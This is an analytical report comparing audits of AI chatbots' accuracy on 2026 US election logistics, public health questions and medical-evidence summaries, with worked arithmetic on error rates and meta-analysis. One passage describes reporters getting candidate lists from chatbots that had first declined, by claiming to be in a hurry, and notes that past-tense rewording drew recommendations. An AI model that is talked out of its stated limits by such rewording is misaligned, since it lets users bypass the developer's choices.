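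Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a non-profit that researches democracy, tested seven products in October. NPR reports that 13.9 per cent of their answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9 per cent contained errors that could lead someone to miss a deadline, vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all questions, including those about candidates and polls, 5.1 per cent of answers had a clear factual error, and 10.9 per cent had either a clear factual error or a misleading claim.

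Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, found at least one factual error in almost 40 per cent of the answers it collected from eight models, according to AFP. MundoNow's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026) reports that the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, found at least one factual error in 32.5 per cent of answers and a problem with citations in 34.7 per cent.

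States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search. In 2025, 8.2 per cent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 per cent of Google's contained verifiable factual errors. When the group retested both in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in 2026, it found none, according to CyberScoop (2026). But the group also reported that ChatGPT's lists of candidates were incomplete in nearly 90 per cent of queries about governors' races. These omissions didn't count as factual errors because a list can leave out candidates without stating anything false.

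### Why the rates disagree

The definition of a fault is one of four things that vary between audits. Different definitions can produce very different failure rates for the same answers. *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, in The Straits Times, reports that Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots in the spring. Nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90 per cent failed once Forum AI also counted bias and poor choice of sources.

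| What varies | Gives a lower rate | Gives a higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | Single claims: 2% are wrong (an invented figure) | Answers made of 25 such claims: 40% contain an error |
| Definition of a fault | Factual errors only: 36% of Forum AI's spring answers on elections | Errors, bias or poor sources: 90% of the same answers |
| Question mix | Voting rules in Georgia: 7% outdated or wrong, in the test by de la Fuente and colleagues | Voting rules in Ohio: 28%, in the same test |
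| Access route | The website or app that voters use, with all its safeguards | A direct connection to the model, which may lack some of them |

The row on units rests on simple arithmetic. If each claim has a probability *e* of being wrong, and errors are independent, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *e* is 2 per cent, the chance of at least one error is about 10 per cent for an answer with five claims and 40 per cent for one with 25. Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers these chances somewhat. But election answers are long. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026), about a Princeton University audit, reports that ChatGPT's answers averaged 731 words before the vote. An audit that marks an answer of that length as wrong for any error will report a high error rate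 even for a fairly accurate model.

Definitions also get lost when people repeat a figure. *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, an anchorchange post, states in its subtitle that the tools "are wrong 90% of the time", although its text correctly explains that the figure includes partisan lean and citations to state-controlled media. The post also describes the answers as "expert-judged", but Forum AI graded them with its own AI model, which it had built with experts' help.

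De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies, and wrote some questions about those changes. States United asked more basic questions, such as who was on the ballot for governor. This probably explains why States United found no errors in Pennsylvania, while de la Fuente and colleagues found that every model gave an outdated answer there, in English or Spanish, about mistakes on postal ballots. The models warned that election offices could reject a ballot just because the voter had misdated the envelope, but a court had ruled against that in 2025.

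The overall error rate also depends on which products are tested. On IFPG's voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. If all seven products answered the same number of questions, the five other than Claude and Copilot averaged about 8 per cent, well below the published 13.9 per cent for all seven.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, disputes whether IFPG tested what voters use. IFPG did part of its testing through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send questions to a model without the website or app. Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman told NPR that some of Claude's key safeguards may therefore not have been active. IFPG replied that, in a separate internal study, it had found Claude's answers through the API and the web interface comparable.

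That is the right check to make, though outsiders can't tell how close "comparable" is without published figures. The objection is sound in principle. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says that by late October ChatGPT included voting information from Democracy Works, a non-profit that compiles it with state and local officials. In the Princeton audit, 78 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works. A test through the API could miss this entirely. Anthropic has a partnership with the same non-profit, so Claude's website may well have also had an advantage. De la Fuente and colleagues reached five of their six models through the API and warn that voters may see different answers.

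### More errors on deadlines than on candidates

Forum AI's pre-election study found that chatbots made mistakes about voting logistics more often than about candidates. Some mistakes were about simple, uncontested facts. For example, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash gave 3 November as the last day to request a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, a week too late.

Even simple voting rules can change between elections, and the models sometimes gave outdated ones. For 2026, Arizona voters had five calendar days after the election to fix a signature that officials could not match, but all the models except Gemini gave the older rule of five business days. Since 2024, any adult citizen has been able to witness an absentee ballot in Minnesota, but the models often cited the old requirement of a registered voter or a notary. De la Fuente and colleagues advise election offices to look for outdated pages on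 their own websites, since a chatbot's search can easily pick up instructions from the previous election cycle.

Models also omit details when the question is broad. Utah asks postal voters for a four-digit identification number, but officials will still count a ballot without one if the signature matches. When the researchers asked directly about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Across three broader questions about postal voting, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the number, and only 4 of those explained that officials could still count a ballot without it.

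Still, the finding doesn't show that chatbots handle candidates well, because slant is harder to count than factual errors. When Forum AI asked Claude why people should vote for Don Davis, a congressman from North Carolina, the answer listed "former school superintendent" among his credentials, but that credential belonged to someone else. That counts as an error, but an answer that listed four real achievements for Davis and only one for his opponent would not.

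Some influences on chatbots' answers about candidates would not appear in a count of factual errors. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study for a Democratic-aligned firm in which chatbots kept returning to the website of Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, because its pages on the issues were detailed and clearly labelled. The Republicans' economic message came through more coherently than the Democrats', apparently because Republicans repeat it more consistently. IFPG also found that chatbots tended to cite less trustworthy websites when questions repeated opponents' attacks on a candidate.

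IFPG's results also differ somewhat from Forum AI's. IFPG's researchers concluded that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. A voter who wants a reliable answer about a deadline may therefore do better to switch chatbots than to worry about which subjects chatbots answer reliably.

### Which mistakes a voter can catch

*ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on a *Washington Post* test of 3,000 chatbot-written voter guides. The chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an exact address 48 per cent of the time, and 22 per cent of the districts they did name were wrong. Out of every 100 attempts, then, 48 produced no district, about 11 the wrong one and about 41 the right one. These rates do not measure how many people the errors would mislead.

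Wilkins's article presents the 48 per cent as the error rate, but the 11 wrong districts are worse than the missing ones. A voter can see that a district is missing and look it up. A guide to the neighbouring district looks complete and lists real candidates, none of whom may be on that voter's ballot.

The share of people a chatbot misleads is roughly its error rate multiplied by the share of those errors that users fail to notice in time. If a chatbot is wrong in 14 per cent of answers but always links to the official page, and two-thirds of its users check, it misleads just under 5 per cent of them. Another that is wrong in only 6 per cent of answers, but gives no link and has no users who check, misleads 6 per cent. The published audits measure error rates, but none tracked whether voters checked the answers. One discouraging sign is that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed people to the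 state's official election website in less than half of the answers that States United collected.

A wrong deadline is also harder to recover from than a wrong polling station. A voter who goes to the wrong station in the morning can usually reach the right one by evening, but one who believes Gemini about the Pennsylvania deadline discovers the mistake after the deadline has passed.

Voters have good reason to distrust a chatbot's answer if it has no links. In the test by de la Fuente and colleagues, only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. However, links are not good evidence that an answer is accurate. Forum AI's spring study found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried factual errors. This may be because they were the longest answers and so had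 the most claims to get wrong.

The share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71 per cent in English to 55 per cent in Spanish, and incomplete or unclear answers accounted for about 10 of those 16 points. When asked "¿Puedo votar por correo?" (can I vote by post?) for each state, the models answered fully 42 per cent of the time, 35 points less than in English. Omissions are the hardest errors for a voter to catch. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, so they would not look as if a deadline or an accepted form of identification was missing. Checking each sentence against the official website would not reveal the gap either, because every sentence in the answer would be correct.

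GPT-5.5 lost only 7 points in Spanish, while Muse Spark, DeepSeek and Gemini each lost more than 20, so a large gap is avoidable. OpenAI says the Democracy Works information now reaches ChatGPT users in every language, which may narrow the gap further. De la Fuente and colleagues also want developers to make models flag rules that are conditional or have recently changed, because the models often answered questions about them with complete certainty. Flags would show voters which answers to check, though they would not make the answers more accurate.

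### The fabricated video of James Talarico

Chatbots did much better when someone presented them with a false claim. The models that de la Fuente and colleagues tested refuted 91 per cent of the leading questions in English and 89 per cent in Spanish, and affirmed the claim in only 1 to 2 per cent of cases. A language model graded the answers, but analysts who checked a 5 per cent sample found its grading at least 92 per cent accurate. Chatbots also did not endorse well-known conspiracy theories, such as claims of rigged voting machines, even when the Brennan Center's researchers pressed them repeatedly. NPR got similar results when it tested chatbots on foreign propaganda in the summer.

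All these tests used claims old enough for fact-checkers to have dealt with them. A false story has its largest audience before fact-checkers reach it, as happened in Texas two weeks before the vote. On 20 October an X account posted a fabricated video in which a man posing as a former pupil of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, accused Talarico of sexual assault. Talarico had been a teacher and had taught someone with the name the man used, but the man in the video was not that pupil. The real former pupil told a fact-checking site that Talarico had never abused him, according to Mother Jones' *Putin is meddling in the midterms to help Trump* (2026).

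Researchers attributed the video to Storm-1516, a Russian network that had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, in 2024. IBTimes UK's *Russia-Linked AI Fakes Steal Real Americans' Identities To Target Democratic Senate Candidates* (2026) reports that people viewed the first post more than 850,000 times in 24 hours. X then removed the original posts, though copies were still circulating a week later.

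Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot all repeated the accusation when NewsGuard, which had worked with NPR on its propaganda test, asked about it. Microsoft told AFP that little reliable information had been available at the time and that Copilot later identified the claim as fabricated. Google said its systems had quickly updated. AFP's own test supports both companies' claims that their tools had updated, because the tools cited fact-checks once fact-checkers had widely debunked the story.

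Microsoft's explanation is probably accurate, but it is a poor defence, because a lack of reliable information about a sexual-assault accusation is a reason not to repeat it. An answer could have said that the only source was a video from an account about a month old and that nobody had confirmed who the speaker was. The tools may not have been able to do much more, since most of the systems the Brennan Center tested were bad at recognising AI-generated images. But a chatbot doesn't need to detect a fake to notice that no news organisation has confirmed a story.

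The high refutation rates therefore seem to measure mainly how well chatbots pass on other people's fact-checking. De la Fuente and colleagues suspect the same. The models they tested did best on specific, much-debunked claims about past elections and worse on vaguer ones. Only Grok refuted the premise of a leading question about "ballot harvesting" in North Carolina, which means collecting other people's postal votes.

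### Advice on whom to vote for

A Yale University experiment tested whether chatbots would suggest a candidate. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* (2026) ("American study") reports that the experiment involved about 2,500 adults who lived in the 35 states with Senate races and used chatbots at least weekly. In October they talked to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini about the election in their own words. Most wanted basic information, but 36 per cent asked for help choosing a candidate. The share among all voters is probably much lower, since many seldom or never use chatbots.

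The chatbots suggested candidates more often when users had described their views. When users asked for a recommendation without giving their views, only Grok gave one with any regularity, in 14 per cent of conversations. When users did describe their views, ChatGPT suggested a candidate in 79 per cent of conversations and Claude in 40 per cent, with Grok and Gemini in between.

The Princeton researchers found almost the opposite. They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races and sent fixed questions through the users' own accounts. One question was whom a Texan who cared most about the cost of living should choose for the Senate. Before the election, ChatGPT explicitly recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers. Instead, it set out the candidates' positions and left the choice to the user.

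The most likely explanation is that the Yale participants had conversations, while each Princeton question named one priority and had no follow-up. NPR's reporters found that a conversation can change the outcome. All five chatbots they tried declined at first to recommend anyone. When the reporters then wrote that they were in a hurry and needed a quick list of, for example, the most left-leaning candidates on abortion, every chatbot except Gemini supplied names. The study that NOTUS described also concluded that chatbots won't endorse a candidate when asked. Testing a chatbot with single questions will therefore make it seem more reticent than many of its users find it.

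It is less clear that the advice is harmful. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center told NPR that a chatbot should explain where candidates stand and not recommend any. Yet newspapers have long published quizzes that match readers to candidates, and asking which candidate shares one's stated views is a fairly factual question. Everyone who takes a quiz sees the same questions, but in a conversation the chatbot selects them. The Yale researchers point out that this affects what people reveal and therefore which candidate they are matched with. A chatbot that asks about taxes first could recommend a different party to the same voter than one that starts with abortion. This phase of the Yale study did not measure whether the recommendations were accurate or politically biased, or settle whether they changed anyone's vote.

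The Princeton team used two AI models to judge whether the answers were slanted. When ChatGPT could use its memory of a user's earlier conversations, its answers moved towards that user's party by 0.10 standard deviations. This is some evidence that chatbots reinforce people's existing leanings, but the effect is very small. A week after the election, among 167 users, the shift was 0.08 and no longer statistically significant.

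After the vote, the researchers put the same questions in the past tense, asking whom the user should have voted for, and ChatGPT now named a candidate in 34 of 616 answers. Most of those named were Democrats, though the priorities that CITP Blog mentions, such as childcare costs and corporate corruption, may suit Democratic platforms better than border security would. Memory made no difference, with 17 recommendations when it was on and 17 when it was off. ChatGPT no longer cited Democracy Works in its answers to these questions, though it had done so often before the election.

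The researchers can't tell whether ChatGPT became less cautious because the election was over or because the question was in the past tense. If the tense was the reason, people could have got recommendations before polling day just by rewording their question.

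## Health questions from the public

Many people who ask a chatbot about their health are deciding whether to see a doctor. In a KFF poll, 41 per cent of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before making that decision (cited in *CARE-Bench*, 2026, a test of how well models advise patients on the urgency of care). An answer helps these people only if they then decide well, but most studies of medical chatbots grade only the answer.

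### An audit designed to provoke errors

In April 2026, Nicholas Tiller of the Lundquist Institute in California and six colleagues published a widely reported audit of five chatbots in *BMJ Open*. In February 2025 they had asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each, ten on each of five topics (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance). Examples in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) include "Does 5G cause cancer?", "Is the carnivore diet healthy?" and "Will women ever beat men in an elite marathon?"

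Two experts in each subject rated the 250 answers. According to BMJ Group's press release, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, they called an answer problematic if a layperson who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly end up with an ineffective treatment or come to harm. They rated 49.6 per cent of the answers problematic, including the 19.6 per cent they rated highly problematic.

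The type of question made a large difference. Closed questions often had one correct answer, such as yes or no, while open-ended ones usually called for a list. The press release gives two of the counts for open-ended questions, and the rest can be calculated by subtraction.

| Rating | Closed questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Not problematic | 75 (60%) | 51 (41%) |
| Somewhat problematic | 41 (33%) | 34 (27%) |
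| Highly problematic | 9 (7%) | 40 (32%) |

Answers to open-ended questions were problematic about one and a half times as often as answers to closed ones, and highly problematic more than four times as often. One likely reason is that an answer in the form of a list contains more claims. Another is that "Which supplements are best for overall health?" prompts a chatbot to recommend something, while "Does 5G cause cancer?" prompts it to say no. Carsten Eickhoff, a professor of medical data science, says in The Straits Times' *AI chatbots are pretty bad at dishing out health advice* that most real health questions are open-ended. If so, the 32 per cent rate of highly problematic answers to open-ended questions is a better guide to ordinary use than the overall rate of 19.6 per cent.

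The rate of problematic answers also varied by subject. It was about a quarter for cancer and vaccines, which implies about two-thirds for the other three subjects. An audit of only cancer and vaccines would have found about half the overall rate.

According to the press release, 58 per cent of Grok's answers were highly problematic. Eickhoff gives 58 per cent as the share that were problematic at all, which is much more likely. If 29 of Grok's 50 answers had been highly problematic, the other four chatbots would have had only 20 such answers between them, yet the study found no significant difference in quality among the five.

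### Alternatives to chemotherapy

The raters paid particular attention to false balance. The clearest example came from a question about which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy for treating cancer. The chatbots warned that the alternatives were unproven, but then gave acupuncture, herbal medicine and "cancer-fighting diets" the same consideration as chemotherapy, according to Futurism's *AI Chatbots Telling Cancer Patients to Try Useless Woo-Woo Treatments*. HealthDay's *Study finds AI chatbots can give misleading health advice* (2026) reports that some chatbots also directed people to clinics that offer such treatments. Michael Foote, a doctor at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center who was not involved in the study, told NBC News that some of these products can damage the liver, and that others hurt patients who rely on them instead of conventional treatment.

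Someone who asks a chatbot which alternative treatments are better than chemotherapy is assuming that some are, so a good answer would begin by saying that none is known to be. If the chatbot lists alternatives instead, the person will probably treat the list as the answer, even if it includes a warning and every sentence in it is true.

The paper also criticises "hedging language that provided false balance", in a passage quoted in eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers*. In summaries of scientific papers, the usual fault was dropping hedges such as "may". In health answers, adding a hedge can also mislead, because "may help some patients" makes an untested diet sound like a treatment with modest evidence. So a developer can't fix both faults just by telling a model to hedge more or less.

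Raters can easily judge false balance in answers about chemotherapy, but it is much harder to judge in answers about nutrition, where there is less rigorous evidence. An answer that presents both sides of the debate over the carnivore diet might show false balance, or it might be a fair account of weak evidence. The chatbots got their worst scores on nutrition, and some of those ratings may reflect the raters' own views on an unsettled subject.

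### The same chatbot with other questions

Tiller and colleagues wrote the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation, and acknowledge that this may have overstated how common problematic answers are. They also used the free versions available in February 2025. Hedrih lists the ChatGPT version as 3.5, which dates from November 2022.

In the NBC interview, Tiller defended the wording by saying that people who already believe in raw milk will ask about it in language that reflects the belief. That is a good reason to include leading questions, but it doesn't show how many real questions are leading. Without that number, nobody can convert the 49.6 per cent into a rate for ordinary users.

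Other studies of the same generation of models found far fewer faults. *Using ChatGPT to evaluate cancer myths and misconceptions* found that ChatGPT's answers to 13 plainly worded questions from the US National Cancer Institute's page on cancer myths were 96.9 per cent accurate. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, reviewers marked 5.4 per cent of chatbots' answers about weight-loss surgery as incorrect, against 17.3 per cent of human experts' answers. They considered about 3 per cent of the chatbots' answers potentially harmful or misleading, against 10 per cent of the experts'. The second study is some of the best evidence in chatbots' favour because it compares them with human experts, and most audits include no human comparison.

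One study found no incorrect answers from ChatGPT-3.5 on weight-loss surgery, while Tiller's raters found 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers problematic. If both studies name the version correctly, the difference comes from the questions they asked and how they defined a fault.

Chatbots can give bad advice even when they aren't asked trick questions. Draelos and colleagues tested four chatbots on patients' requests for medical advice. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that between 21.6 per cent (Claude) and 43.2 per cent (Llama) of the answers were problematic, and between 5 and 13 per cent were unsafe. An editorial, *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), describes failures in a study of the same four chatbots, such as recommending that infants drink water and leaving out emergency precautions for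 a miscarriage.

Newer models seem more accurate, at least on narrow subjects. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested four chatbots on a wrist injury, with 11 answers from each. Reviewers found no inaccurate or misleading statements from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity, but found them in four answers each from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They judged none of the 44 answers potentially harmful. Chatbots still omit information and invent references. In a 2026 study, six chatbots averaged 80 per cent accuracy on chronic cough, but all omitted significant clinical information, according to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*. In the rosacea study, between 18 and 50 per cent of ChatGPT-5.2's references did not exist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70 per cent of the questions, which is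 less misleading than inventing them.

### Google's AI Overviews

People who never open a chatbot can still get medical advice from a language model through AI Overviews, the AI summaries in Google's search results. In January 2026 the *Guardian* published an investigation in which health experts called several of them misleading. Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'* describes the main examples:

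- A search for the normal range of liver blood tests produced "masses of numbers" with no allowance for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality.
- A search about vaginal cancer listed the Pap test, which screens for cervical cancer.
- An answer on pancreatic cancer told patients to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said it could leave patients too unwell for treatment.

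The Pap test answer was false, and the liver answer omitted information readers need to interpret the numbers. The pancreatic cancer answer is harder to classify. EMARKETER's *AI Overviews stumble on some health queries* says the advice is not wrong but lacks crucial context, because patients who follow it may eat too few calories during treatment.

Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, and that its clinicians had found the information "not inaccurate" in many instances and supported by high-quality websites. The complaint about screenshots is reasonable, because readers can't tell from part of a summary what the whole summary omitted. Otherwise, Google mainly defended the summaries as faithful to their sources, but a summary can correctly report a reputable website's general advice on fat and still harm a patient who is losing weight during chemotherapy. On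 the pancreatic example, Google also said that the overview explained different types of fatty food so that readers could see what applied to them.

Google declined to comment on individual removals, but when Tom's Guide repeated the searches, the liver query no longer produced an AI Overview and the one on vaginal cancer made the distinction about Pap tests. Fixes to searches that a newspaper has named don't show how the system answers others. The *Guardian* collected examples and did not estimate an error rate, so it didn't establish how common such answers are.

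The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also covers the investigation. Its summary, labelled "AI generated", refers to "dangerous recommendations for cancer and liver disease patients". As Tom's Guide describes it, though, the liver example was a set of numbers with no recommendation.

### The Oxford trial

A study that gives chatbots to members of the public can measure what people decide. Bean, Payne and colleagues ran such a trial at the University of Oxford in late 2024. They released the results in April 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published them in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

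Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, including one about a student who develops a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions that each scenario might indicate. The researchers then gave each of 1,298 UK adults one or two scenarios and asked which health service they needed and which conditions they had considered.

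The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group provided 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, without participants.

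| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right service, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right service in less than 44.2 per cent. The control group did about as well at choosing a service but better at naming conditions, with odds of naming a relevant one 1.76 times as high (95 per cent range 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the chatbot users named a relevant condition, about 47 per cent of the control group did. The paper's abstract describes the chatbot users as "no better than the control group" on both measures, which understates the control group's advantage in naming conditions.

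The scoring may have exaggerated the fall from 95 to 34 per cent. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses were not penalised, so longer lists had an advantage. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. In the conversations, 34 per cent of the conditions the models suggested were correct. If each suggestion had an independent 34 per cent chance of being right, a list of seven would contain a correct one about 95 per cent of the time.

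The choice of service is a fairer comparison because participants and models each gave one answer. The models alone were right in 56.3 per cent of cases, about 12 points above the best group of participants. That gap is still large, but the models themselves were not very good at deciding how urgently somebody needed care.

### Where the information was lost

Participants did not always give the chatbot the information it needed. When the models had the whole scenario, they named a relevant condition 95 per cent of the time, but they mentioned one in only 69 per cent of conversations with participants. In 16 of the 30 transcripts Bean and colleagues read, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where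 the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Two participants with the headache scenario wrote very similar messages to GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model, but only the second participant had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. Sudden onset is an important sign of bleeding around the brain, which partly justifies the different answers. The first answer was still dangerous, since the symptoms both participants described can indicate meningitis, and a doctor would have asked how the headache began.

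*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between tests, which start from a well-described case, and patients, who often start with a vague or misleading account. Eickhoff describes a related result from *JAMA Network Open*, in which 21 models given only basic details such as age, sex and symptoms failed to suggest the right set of possible diagnoses more than 80 per cent of the time. Their accuracy rose above 90 per cent when they were given examination findings and laboratory results.

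Information was also lost between the models' replies and participants' final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 69 per cent of conversations, but only about half as many final answers included one. Participants seem to have had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. Of the conditions they listed, 38.7 per cent were correct, compared with 34 per cent of those the models suggested, so their selection was only slightly better than picking at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

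The models' errors made this harder. In two cases, a model gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In another, a model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem. One model advised a participant in Britain to call a partial US telephone number and, in the same conversation, Australia's emergency line.

A better model by itself might raise the share of participants who named a relevant condition from 34.5 to about 50 per cent. This estimate assumes that everyone who named one got it from the chatbot, which means that people kept a relevant suggestion about half the time (34.5/69). It also assumes that they would still keep half if the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition in every conversation. The control group did about as well with search engines, although an audit of the better model's answers would give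 it a perfect score. People might well keep more of a better model's suggestions, especially if it made fewer wrong ones, but only a test with people could show that.

### Exams and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues checked whether exam scores would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 questions from medical licensing exams on the same conditions. The models usually passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80 per cent while the people using it scored below 20 per cent.

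The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of conversations, far more often than people did, and chose the right service in 57.3 per cent. They were also too consistent, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right service or none did. How well they named conditions in a scenario was unrelated to how well real people did.

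The trial has limits. The participants were not ill or frightened, and they could consult a written account of their symptoms, which probably made the symptoms easier to describe. The scenarios covered common conditions, and the models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. A trial with 600 responses per group is also a poor way to find rare but lethal advice. An audit is better suited to that because it can include thousands of questions.

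Medical training seems to help people use these tools. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial in which students with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without one. Medical students know which symptoms to report and can reject a poor suggestion, both of which participants in the Oxford study found hard.

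### ChatGPT Health and four emergencies

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which can also interpret users' laboratory results and wearable-device data. The first independent safety evaluation appeared in *Nature Medicine* the following month, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*. For the evaluation, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 cases and presented each to ChatGPT Health in 16 variations. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that the service recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 per cent of emergencies and too urgent in 65 per cent of non-urgent cases.

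The emergency figure comes from only four of the 60 cases, two about asthma and two about ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They also question the test's format, which told the chatbot to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (emergency department now), and barred it from asking questions.

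The researchers tried other formats on newer general models, though not on ChatGPT Health itself. In an asthma case of their own, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in none of the 25 attempts with letter choices and in all 25 in its own words. Both Claude models answered correctly in all 25 attempts in both formats.

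But free text did not help on the original 60 cases. Six models scored 81.8 per cent with the original format and 78.7 per cent when the researchers rewrote the cases as ordinary messages and allowed free answers. On the four emergencies, the share of answers that were not urgent enough rose from 17 to 50 per cent. All the free-text answers judged not urgent enough recommended same-day care, which the graders placed under C (within 24 to 48 hours). So the 52 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, but it is also not safe to assume that chatbots do well when they can answer in free text.

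For these emergencies, 60 per cent of the free-text answers made the advice to seek more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report. That could be good advice for a patient who does the check, but it is useless if the patient stops reading or misjudges the result. *CARE-Bench* gives the example of a user who writes only "I feel dizzy". The answer contains relevant medical information, but it leaves the questions the user needs to answer until the end, which a dizzy person may never reach. Neither test included a patient who could reply to the chatbot.

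*Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analyses 116,890 consultations that real patients had on the website of Symptomate, a symptom checker, between January and August 2025. Users chose between a fixed questionnaire and a conversation with a language model, so any difference in results could come from differences between the people who chose each. The logs record how urgent the system rated each case and what users said they would do next. Research on whether people follow chatbots' health advice has also relied largely on stated intentions, according to *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*. To find out whether Symptomate's users got the right care, researchers would need to link the consultations to medical records, which would be difficult because the logs are anonymous and the site does not belong to a particular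 health system.

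## Summaries of medical research for clinicians and guideline writers

Doctors and the committees that write treatment guidelines usually rely on systematic reviews rather than a single study. In a systematic review, researchers search for every study on a question, decide which ones qualify, judge how trustworthy each is and draw a conclusion from the whole set. Many reviews include a meta-analysis, a calculation that combines the studies' results into one estimate. A review takes 67 weeks on average (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025, *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*), so people want language models to do some of the work.

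A model can overstate the findings of a single paper. Combining the findings of several papers is harder, because the right conclusion about the whole set may not appear in any of them.

### Three inconclusive trials that add up to a benefit

Suppose three fictional trials test whether a drug prevents deaths after a heart attack. Each trial reports a risk ratio, the risk of death on the drug divided by the risk on placebo, so a ratio below 1 means a lower risk on the drug. Statisticians usually work with the ratio's logarithm. All three trials find a log risk ratio of −0.25 with a standard error of 0.15. The 95 per cent confidence interval is −0.25 ± 1.96 × 0.15, which corresponds to a risk ratio between 0.58 and 1.04. Since that range includes 1, all three papers will report no significant difference.

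A meta-analysis weights each result *y* by its precision, *w* = 1/SE², and takes the average:

pooled estimate = Σ*wy* / Σ*w*, with standard error 1/√Σ*w*

The three weights are equal here, so the estimate stays at −0.25, but its standard error falls to 0.15/√3, or 0.087. The pooled risk ratio is 0.78, with an interval of 0.66 to 0.92. If 10 in 100 patients would die on placebo, about 8 would die on the drug.

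A summary that counts significant results would show none in three trials, and most readers would conclude that the drug doesn't work. If the true effect is −0.25, that conclusion is wrong, but a trial of this size has only about a 38 per cent chance of finding a significant effect. Most new trials would therefore also find none, and anyone counting significant results would become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

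Pooling trials can also mislead if they are flawed or too different from each other. In the table, one of the three trials changes at a time.

| Evidence | Pooled risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three trials as reported | 0.78 | 0.66 to 0.92 |
| One trial was biased, and a sound version would have found a log risk ratio of 0 | 0.85 | 0.71 to 1.00 |
| One trial, in patients over 75, found +0.25 | 0.92 | 0.78 to 1.09 |

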